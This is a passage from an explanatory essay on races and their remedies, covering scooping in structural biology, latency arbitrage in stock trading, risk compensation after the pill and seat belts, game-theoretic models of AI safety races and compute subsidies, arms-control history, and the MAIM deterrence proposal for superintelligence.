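In the public groups' work, quality still fell as potential rose, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two slopes, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. The remaining 0.3 could come from difficulty that their measures miss, or from some rivalry among the public groups. So 0.4 is the safer figure for the harm done by racing, and they regard it as a lower bound.

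They also surveyed scientists, randomly varying the wording of the questions. Among 309 structural biologists, those who imagined a project fit for a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for a more modest project. In a second question, those told that another team was probably doing the same work said they would take 11 months to finish, while those told they were probably alone said 17. The first group also planned fewer checks, although their score for care was only 3.4 percent lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers across ten fields mostly showed the same pattern. The small effect on checks could be an underestimate, because people may not like to admit to cutting corners.

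Other scientists' later versions of the same structures close about three quarters of the gap in quality, but an improved version takes 3.1 years on average to appear and usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost by multiplying the number of repeated structures by the price of producing one.

| | Repeated structures | Cost of each | Total since 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 18,963 | $80,000 | $1.5 billion |
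| Highest estimate | 54,816 | $160,000 | $8.8 billion |

The highest estimate includes every repeat, even those that improved nothing. Some of the repeats that did bring an improvement would presumably have happened without a race, as equipment got better. The lowest estimate counts only repeats that made up the full loss of quality. Neither includes the harm from waiting for better structures, which may matter for medicine because designing a drug from a protein's shape requires a fairly sharp image. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of one common standard.

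### What second place is really worth

The more a scientist loses by coming second, the more she should hurry. Hill and Stein (2025) measured that loss in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, two or more teams had independently finished the same structure and placed it in the archive before a rival's result became public. The losers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners, a split of 56 to 44, whereas economic models often assume that the winner takes everything.

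They also surveyed 822 structural biologists, asking them to imagine that a paper in *Science* had beaten theirs soon after they finished. The last column of the table shows the real races most like this scenario.

| | What scientists expected | All projects or races | Most similar real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing the paper anyway | 67% | 85% | 98% |
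| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Scientists thus greatly overestimate both the penalty for publishing second and how often they will face it. They overestimate most for the small leads that they rush to avoid giving their rivals. When two competing papers came out within a month of each other, there was no difference in citations. The gap grew to about 50 percent when the second paper came out eight months later, though a team that far behind may have had other problems.

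Scientists who lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers received 34 percent fewer. Young scientists who worry about being scooped exaggerate the danger, but it is real. The reward for finishing first also depends on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beats an obscure one gets 65 percent of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46 percent.

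Some journals have tried to protect scientists who are second to report a finding. In 2017, *eLife* announced that it would not penalise a manuscript because a similar paper had appeared a few weeks or months earlier. *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal policy in 2018 of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, and its editors wrote that "summiting Everest second is still an incredible achievement". Scientists still compete to publish first under these policies, but they risk less by spending another month checking their results.

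These policies target the source of most of the citation penalty, which is having to publish in a less prominent journal. When both papers appear in equally prominent journals, the difference in citations shrinks to about 4 percent. But the most prestigious journals still seem to favor novelty. Of the scooped papers that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's paper came out, so a scientist who hopes to publish in one of those journals still has good reason to hurry.

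It is unclear whether the policies have slowed anyone down. Hill and Stein measured the penalty for being scooped and how much scientists rush, but they didn't compare scientists' behaviour before and after a journal changed its rules. One publisher would share its records with them only anonymously, because it feared giving public evidence that it printed scooped papers. Such secrecy defeats the policy's purpose, because scientists can't slow down in response to a policy they don't know about. Telling scientists the true penalty might achieve as much as a new policy, and Hill and Stein hope their results will have this effect.

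Structural biologists had a stronger norm in the field's early days. A team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could usually count on others to leave the rest of the work to it. Hill and Stein find this sensible, because rivalry is most useful while nobody knows whether a project will succeed, and growing the crystals was the uncertain part. But the norm was only a custom, and as the field grew and fewer proteins remained unsolved, scientists could no longer enforce it and became secretive instead.

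Less rivalry would also have drawbacks. The hope of getting credit for being first encourages people to work hard and publish what they find, so Hill and Stein decline to say that science should be less competitive overall.

### A contest over microseconds

Stock traders race over much shorter periods. A typical exchange processes orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00 when news raises its value to £10.03. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. Whoever's message arrives first gets the 3 pence. All the firms saw the news at the same moment, so a firm can win only by being faster.

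Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space beside the exchanges' own computers to gain a few millionths of a second. A firm that offers to buy or sell shares must expect some of its offers to be sniped, so it charges everyone slightly more to trade. According to the slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, the gains from sniping look roughly constant however fast the firms become, so the spending does not use up the opportunities.

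Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute all trades at the same price. Within each batch, traders would compete on price, and it would not matter whose order arrived first.

Suppose traders A and B both want the share at £10.00, and A is always 10 microseconds faster. Today A gets it every time. With batches, both orders normally reach the same auction. If A bids £10.01, B can bid £10.02, and neither has reason to stop until the price is close to £10.03, so the seller receives about what the share is worth. The seller has probably had time to cancel the £10.00 offer anyway, since it too only needs to act before the interval ends.

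A's speed still helps if an interval ends after A's order arrives and before B's does. The chance of this is the length of A's lead divided by the length of the interval. For a lead of 10 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, the chance is one in 10,000.

| A's lead over B | How often A reaches an earlier auction than B |
|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 0.01% |
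| 1 millisecond | 1% |
| 10 milliseconds | 10% |
| 100 milliseconds | 100% |

Spending heavily on a 10-microsecond lead makes no sense when the lead so rarely matters. But a trader with a lead of a tenth of a second would win as often as before.

### How much the trading race costs

For a long time nobody knew how common these races were, because the usual exchange records contain only the orders that succeeded. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of complete message data recorded at the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. The data include failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they show who lost each race as well as who won.

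"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports about 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, roughly one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them.

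An average race was worth about £2. If trader A won every race in one such stock, it would earn about £1,070 a day from its lead of 10 microseconds. With batches of a tenth of a second, it would earn about 11 pence a day from the same lead.

The small sums add up because there are so many of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping costs about 53 pence on a trade of £10,000 outside the races. Investors pay just over £3 in total to trade that amount immediately, so ending the races would cut the cost by about 17 percent. Extending their estimates to stock markets worldwide, the researchers put the sums at stake at around $5 billion a year. This figure is the least certain because it is based on nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

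Defenders of high-speed trading say that it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to find someone to trade with (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Trading did become much cheaper when computers replaced people on the trading floors, but computers would still do the trading under batch auctions, so this is a poor argument for keeping the race. In 2016, the head of an industry lobby group called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". That view is hard to defend now that races account for more than a fifth of trading in London's largest stocks.

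A better objection is that the 17 percent is a prediction. Aquilina and colleagues calculated it using data from an exchange that processed orders one at a time, and assumed that a new design would remove sniping and change nothing else about the market. Budish also co-wrote both the proposal and the study that measured the problem, though his co-authors on the study worked for financial regulators. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the US futures regulator that batches might also make sudden, brief crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be present at each auction, but this is also a prediction.

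Several exchanges have proposed a simpler change, the speed bump, which holds orders briefly before the exchange processes them. If every message is delayed equally, the fastest trader still comes first. To protect a firm whose price is out of date, the exchange has to let the firm's cancellation skip the delay or correct the price itself. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from the Investors' Exchange in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016, and Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. They give no results for any of these and note that regulators do not broadly agree on what to do. The case for delays, like the case for batches, therefore rests mainly on theory.

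An exchange may also be reluctant to act alone. The same American stocks trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so traders who dislike a new rule can easily go elsewhere. Exchanges also sell fast data and space near their computers to the firms that race, and an exchange would lose some of that income if it made speed worthless.

### Short leads and someone to set the rule

In hiring, science and stock trading, these remedies treat competitors who arrive close together as if they had arrived at the same time, so they do little about a long lead. A scientist who is eight months late loses about half the citations, even though some journals will still print her paper, and batching trades doesn't remove the advantage of a trader who is a tenth of a second ahead.

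Commercial leads in AI are often short. DeepSeek, for example, soon released a rival to OpenAI's o1. Suppose a government bought AI systems every June and compared everything then available. A company that finished in March would have no advantage over one that finished in May, so skipping two months of tests to finish sooner wouldn't help it win the contract. But this would stop working if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few weeks became a decisive lead in capability.

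Somebody also has to have the power to set the rule. The graduate schools had a council and the gastroenterologists had their professional organisations, while journals and exchanges control their own procedures. These bodies could act because they influenced how competitors won. An editor decides whether to publish the second team to reach a result, and an exchange decides whose order it fills. The crystallographers had no such body, and their norm disappeared when the field became crowded. AI developers get their rewards from millions of customers, investors and rival governments, and nobody decides for all of these groups how much being first is worth.

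## Making the behaviour safer, and whether people then take more risk

A protective technology benefits whoever adopts it, even if nobody else does, so it can work in AI development even though no single body can set every developer's rewards. Contraception is a clear example, and it also shows how removing one consequence of a behaviour can affect seemingly unrelated decisions.

### What the pill changed besides pregnancy

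The US Food and Drug Administration approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. Young married women took it up quickly, but most young single women had to wait, because until the late 1960s no state let a doctor prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent. States then lowered the age of majority or gave minors more rights, partly because the Vietnam War had changed attitudes to young people, and they did so in different years.

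Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used these differences to estimate the pill's effects. They compared women who turned 18 before and after their state's reform with women of the same ages in states that reformed at other times. Among about 60,000 college graduates, access to the pill at 18 lowered the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points, from an average of 41 percent.

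Goldin and Katz also estimate that the pill explains 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of the 1.7-point rise, from 1970 to 1990, in the share of women graduates working as lawyers or doctors (including dentists and vets). The evidence for this estimate is weaker because it comes from comparing women born in different years across the whole country. Feminism and new laws against discrimination could therefore account for some of the rise.

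The proposed explanation is that the pill let women postpone marriage without postponing sex. Before the pill, a woman starting long professional training had to choose between abstaining from sex and risking a pregnancy that could end her studies. As more people postponed marriage, waiting also became less of a disadvantage for women who didn't take the pill, because they would still find plenty of unmarried men later. Sex became more common, and single women in the same generations started having it younger.

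Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, found that legal access to the pill before age 21 also made early motherhood less likely and raised the number of women in paid work. But many states changed their laws on contraception and abortion within a few years of each other, and California and New York were early to change both. This makes it hard to tell which reform delayed marriage and motherhood.

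According to a World Bank blog post, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers, 2017) corrected earlier researchers' records of when each state changed its laws, and separated access to the pill from access to abortion. Myers concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution but did not substantially change when women married or had children, whereas legal abortion did.

This is a serious challenge to Goldin and Katz's result on marriage, but it is less damaging to their result on careers. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* points out that a young woman who knows she can control when she has a child may plan a more ambitious life, even if she ends up having children at the same age. Abortion also means that sex need not lead to motherhood, so Myers's findings still support the idea that removing a consequence can change other decisions.

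### When extra risk-taking cancels the benefit

The usual objection to protective measures is risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. American law had recently required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety equipment. Peltzman argued that people responded by driving more dangerously, so more accidents and more pedestrian deaths offset any lives saved inside cars.

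Later evidence on seat belts doesn't support so large an effect. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used the different dates on which American states made belts compulsory to estimate the effect of wearing them. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths among people in cars, and they found no significant rise in deaths among people outside cars.

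Drugs that prevent HIV infection provide a better test, because researchers can assign them at random. In the PROUD trial in England, which Sheena McCormack and colleagues reported in 2016, 544 men who have sex with men received the drug either immediately or after a year. They knew which group they were in, so they could have taken more risks if they felt protected. The drug cut HIV infections by 86 percent, and other sexually transmitted infections were no more common in the group that received it immediately.

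Michael Traeger and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2018 and found more evidence of risk compensation. In most of the studies, men who took the drug had more sex without condoms, and rectal chlamydia became more common. People may still be much safer than before even if they take more risks.

Total harm is the number of acts multiplied by the harm per act. If protection cuts the harm per act by a fraction *s*, total harm rises only if the number of acts grows to more than 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level.

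Goldin and Katz report that in typical use about 12 percent of women relying on condoms become pregnant in a year, compared with 3 percent of women on the pill. If 400 of 1,000 young women are having sex and all rely on condoms, about 48 will become pregnant in a year. If they switch to the pill and the number having sex doubles to 800, about 24 will. For pregnancies to return to 48, the number having sex would have to quadruple to 1,600, which is more than the 1,000 women in the group.

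A weak safeguard is much easier to cancel.

| Cut in harm per act | Growth in the behaviour that cancels it | Change in total harm if the behaviour grows by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 17% higher |
| 25% | 33% | 2.5% lower |
| 50% | 100% | 35% lower |
| 75% | 300% | 67.5% lower |
| 90% | 900% | 87% lower |

The benefits of the behaviour matter as well as the total harm. A couple who have more sex because they worry less about pregnancy have gained something, even if their overall risk is unchanged, whereas a driver's extra speed endangers pedestrians without benefiting them. Risk compensation is therefore a stronger objection when other people bear the risk, as they would in a race to build dangerous AI.

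### Safer weapons that more states would use

People may also respond to protection by switching to a more dangerous action. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this for two states competing to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait, use a powerful version it doesn't fully understand, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. States learn over time, and one that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger.

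Making the powerful version safer reduces the chance that each use causes a disaster, but states that had been holding it back may now decide to use it. The overall danger can rise if the increase in use outweighs the reduction in risk per use.

The table shows two states with equal knowledge, each one step short of mastery, with values from Stafford and colleagues' examples. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly. The powerful version has only a 5 percent chance of failing harmlessly. Enmity is again the cost of losing to the rival as a share of the cost of a disaster.

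| Chance that one use of the powerful version causes a disaster | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 23% |
| 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 12% | 13% | 13% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is 0.3, cutting the disaster risk of each use of the powerful version from 22 to 18 percent more than doubles the overall risk. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, each state expects to lose about 0.22 when both use the weaker version. A state that switches to the powerful version expects to lose that version's disaster risk plus about 0.01, so it switches once the risk is below about 21 percent. Its rival then does the same. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, but it doesn't fall below its starting level until each use carries a risk of about 8 percent.

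When enmity is 0.6, both states use the powerful version from the start, so each improvement makes the race safer. Surprisingly, safety research therefore works best between bitter rivals and can backfire between rivals who had been fairly cautious. The published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise limits the warning to competitors who are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.

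Stafford and colleagues mention fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major military powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade a government that they were ready. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would reduce the danger substantially. They add that in other cases researchers might do more good by improving a less powerful version of the technology, so that states prefer it.

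For AI companies, the worry is greatest when a company is holding back a model because its safeguards are poor, since slightly better safeguards could lead to its release. If the company would have released the model anyway, the improvement is a gain.

### Cheaper computing power

Governments could also try to make safety work cheaper by subsidising what it requires. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies for computing power. But developers can use the same chips to make their AI safer or more capable.

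In this model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and capability. Using 1 percent more computing power on safety improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by α percent, and using 1 percent more on capability raises capability by β percent. More capable AI may be harder to make safe, so each 1 percent rise in capability worsens those odds by θ percent. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the outcome less safe when θβ is greater than α.

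Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer responds to lower prices by using four times as much computing power for each purpose. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by 4^(α − θβ).

| Effect of capability on safety (θ) | Change in the odds of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% better |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | 29% worse |

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so it is unclear whether cheaper computing power would help. If θ is high, a tax on computing power would make the race safer and a general subsidy would make it more dangerous.

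A government could instead subsidise one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the outcome worse by giving the developer more computing power while leaving it in a close race. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers want capability only in order to win. A developer that valued more capable AI for its own sake might keep rushing even without a rival.

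Subsidising the most careful developer reliably improves safety only in some cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, the subsidy should go to that developer. If their views differ only slightly, subsidising the more careful one often makes the outcome less safe, because its rival cuts precautions to keep up. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model for many sets of values, so exceptions are possible.

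None of these subsidies pays specifically for safety work. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such a contract would directly make it more profitable to be careful, provided that somebody could check whether the developer had kept its commitment.

### Requiring or improving safety research

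A government could also require every developer to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety. In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising the share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 67.5 percent, and raising it to 25 percent lowers it to 53.6 percent. If the labs also coordinated their speed, the probability with a 25 percent share would be 4.1 percent.

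The requirement alone achieves so much less partly because spending five times as much on safety doesn't produce five times as much knowledge. Gan assumes that half of what labs learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the amount they spend. So at a 25 percent share, labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast.

The labs also speed up. They raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 75 percent. The safety requirement takes up the rest, so none is left for customers. A real company would need some income, so the model may exaggerate this response.

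Gan also considers safety research that becomes more productive without costing more. The table separates the direct benefit from the labs' reaction.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the original | Catastrophe if labs keep their old speed | Research share after labs adjust | Catastrophe after labs adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| The same | 75% | 50% | 75% |
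| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Better safety research leads competitors to race faster, but this risk compensation offsets only 26 to 34 percent of the gain from the research.

The labs race fastest when safety research is either poor or very good. A lab slows down only if another month would remove enough danger to justify the delay. If the research is poor, the lab learns too little in that month, and if it is very good, there is less danger left to remove. A lab's speed is therefore poor evidence of whether its safety research is working.

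### When faster safety progress makes restraint easier

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more encouraging conclusion. In their model, pacing firms keep level with a safety threshold that advances at speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If safety research moves faster, a pacing firm can too, so it gives up less profit by holding back.

With the profit figures from their earlier example and a constant hazard above the threshold, racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is below 1 − *g*. When the hazard is above 2(1 − *g*), pacing is the only one of the two that can be stable.

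| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Only racing if the hazard is below | Only pacing if the hazard is above | What can last at a hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress can turn a race that nobody would agree to leave into one that firms can leave if they trust each other, and then into one that can't last.

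Faster progress on safety doesn't always stop firms from racing. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far the leading firm is above the threshold. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, racing firms pull ahead of it slowly and face little danger for a long time. With the same profit figures and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium whenever the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance, however close *g* comes to 1. Firms that expect each other to race would then still race, even if pacing together would be more profitable.

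### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in which choice safety research improves. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it makes recklessness less dangerous and therefore more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the threshold speed up to which a firm faces no danger, but a firm at any given distance above the threshold faces the same hazard as before, so care becomes more attractive. In the two-developer game, the first kind of progress raises the payoff from being fast, and the second raises the payoff of 3 that both developers get from being careful.

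Real safety research can do either. If a company finds a better way to contain an AI model that it suspects of having dangerous goals, it may be willing to use such models sooner, as in Stafford and colleagues' theoretical model. If it finds a quicker way to show that an AI model doesn't have dangerous goals, and a careful company would have waited for that evidence anyway, the discovery shortens the wait, so being careful is less of a disadvantage. But a single technique could have both effects, and none of these theoretical models comes with evidence about how AI companies have responded to better safety tools.

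The models also differ in whether safety uses the developers' own resources. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold advances without using any of the firms' resources. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety takes computing power that could have helped the developers win. Publicly funded safety research that every company can use is closer to the first case, while a company's own safety budget is closer to the second.

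Developers can only take more risk if they have been holding back. The bitter rivals in Stafford and colleagues' model already use the most dangerous version, so they cannot cancel the benefit of making it safer. Gan's labs can still speed up, and doing so cancels about a third of the benefit. Developers whose restraint depends on fear of an accident are likely to take the most additional risk in response to a safety improvement. Among them, a small improvement could do more harm than good unless it came with a limit on speed or deployment.

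## Removing the gain from moving first: arms races between states

In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to one another. The race is most dangerous when a state would gain by using its weapons before its rival does. States have sometimes removed that gain without giving up the weapons, and some writers on AI hope to do something similar with the race to superintelligence.

### How each side's weapons drive the other's

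Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who drove ambulances in the First World War, wrote the best-known equations of an arms race. If *x* and *y* are the arms spending of two states, their spending changes over time like this:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to its rival's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which make a state arm even against an unarmed rival.

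Suppose two identical states each start by spending 20, and each has a grievance that adds 10 to its spending each year. In a calm pair, each state also adds 0.2 for every unit its rival spends and cuts 0.4 for every unit it spends itself. In the first year, each raises its spending by 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 + 10, or 6. In a nervous pair, each state adds 0.4 and cuts 0.2 instead, so the first rise is 14.

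| Spending by each state | Start | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm pair | 20 | 26 | 40 | 47 |
| Nervous pair | 20 | 34 | 124 | 383 |

The calm pair's spending levels off at 50, while the nervous pair's grows without limit. In general, spending settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the burden of arms outweighs the states' reactions to each other's arms. Grievances affect the level at which spending settles, but not whether it settles.

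If the nervous pair felt goodwill instead of grievance, so that the 10 became −10, the result would depend on where they started. They would disarm completely within nine years if they started at 40 each, but arm without limit if they started at 60 each.

Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The states in his model don't weigh payoffs, so the model can show how an arms spiral grows but not when a state would do better to leave it. The model matched the rise in European arms spending before 1914 well, but he had only a few yearly figures to compare it with.

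Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why even states that stop to think may still arm. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Arbel and Tokson apply the term to the United States and China, since each country's investment in AI can look like a threat to the other. Jervis compared the situation of two peaceful states to the stag hunt.

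He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A simple test is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it is less than a dollar, both states can be safe at once. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can choose to buy only defensive ones, and a state that buys offensive ones alerts its neighbours.

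| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell the weapons apart** | Most dangerous, because peaceful states must arm as aggressors do | A milder dilemma, because states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| **States can tell the weapons apart** | Aggression may pay, but others see it coming | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the truth. In 1914, European governments expected attack to have the advantage, so they hurried to mobilise. Defence proved much stronger in the trench warfare that soon followed.

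### Nuclear weapons that survive a surprise attack

In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept most of their long-range nuclear weapons at airfields and other fixed sites, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, but only 40 if it strikes first itself, because its strike destroys most of the rival's weapons. A state that puts the chance of an attack at *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting, so it does better to strike once *p* passes 40 percent. Two states that both wanted peace could go to war because each feared the other would attack.

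In November 1960, the submarine USS *George Washington* began the first American patrol with long-range nuclear missiles, carrying 16 of them. An enemy can't count on finding submarines that stay submerged for weeks. If these submarines increase the retaliation loss from 40 to 95, a state gains by striking first only if it is more than 95 percent sure that its rival will attack. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to attack, and *p* falls too. Both sides kept their weapons but no longer stood to gain by using them first.

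The early submarine missiles also helped with Jervis's second variable. They were accurate enough to hit a city but not a protected missile silo, so they were useful for retaliation and nearly useless for disarming an opponent. Strategists call the resulting balance mutual assured destruction. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who anticipated the change in 1946. He wrote that the main purpose of the military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

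Missile defences threatened to bring back the gain from striking first. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 100 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead. If the state launches everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, its interceptors might stop the remaining 100. Defences that do little against a full attack can therefore do much more to protect a state from retaliation after it strikes first.

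In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the two countries agreed to build no more than two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. The treaty kept retaliation certain and gave each side less reason to build extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In Richardson's terms, it lowered *k* and *l*. The United States withdrew in 2002.

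The race continued in other ways. A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but it didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides added warheads. They also made their missiles more accurate. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

Multiple warheads partly restored the advantage of attacking first. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, and each missile carries one warhead, it must use two missiles to destroy one. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five. The submarines remained safe, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation, but missiles in silos became a more tempting target.

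The superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, but there was only one Cold War, so we can't separate the effect of survivable weapons from other causes, including luck. Fear of retaliation also can't explain all of the restraint since 1945, because states with nuclear weapons have fought opponents that had none without using them, as the United States did in Vietnam. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against using nuclear weapons made leaders regard them as unacceptable. Other scholars give more weight to practical worries, such as setting a precedent or damaging the country's reputation.

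In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly the American public holds the norm. They asked people to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save about 20,000 American soldiers, and a clear majority approved of the strike. If the norm explains restraint, it probably works through leaders and officials more than through public opinion.

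### How a limit on battleships moved the race to cruisers

The shift from more missiles to more warheads had a precedent at sea. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning huge battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers.

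| | Capital ships, total tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The five countries scrapped ships, cancelled others and, with a few exceptions, built no new capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands. This made it harder to attack across the ocean, so Japan could feel safe with a smaller fleet.

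The treaty limited the size of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Navies soon designed cruisers at that limit and competed to build them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a remedy. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruiser fleets of the three largest navies, but France and Italy did not accept that part.

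By then, many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

The treaty limited the arms race even though countries turned to building cruisers. Battleship building largely stopped for more than a decade, and cruisers were cheaper and less powerful than battleships. But the ratios, somewhat like fishing quotas, could last only while each country preferred its share to competing for a larger one.

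### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

In 2025 three authors proposed a form of deterrence for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale. Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to make a rival dominant. The argument goes like this:

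1. If a rival alone builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival could dominate every other state. If it loses control, every state is in danger.
2. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded.
3. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will end up in this position by default, and they want to make it more stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend verification, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and a ladder of gradually stronger responses. They hope deterrence would hold for some years, until states could move to a system with better verification.

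In the two-developer game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff of 4 that a fast developer gets against a careful one, by an amount that depends on the fast developer's payoff after sabotage. Suppose sabotage works with probability *q* and only returns the fast developer to the payoff of 3 it would have got from restraint. Racing then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or 4 − *q*. This is more than 3 unless sabotage always works, so the threat doesn't deter racing.

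Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that is sabotaged, since both lose their programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

The threat works better if sabotage also destroys a large investment. If sabotage leaves the developer with a payoff of only 1, racing is worth 4 − 3*q*, and the threat deters racing when sabotage has more than a one-third chance of success. If winning is worth 20 instead of 4, that chance has to be above 89 percent. States have a reason to threaten sabotage because they believe superintelligence would bring total dominance, but that belief also makes the threat less likely to work.

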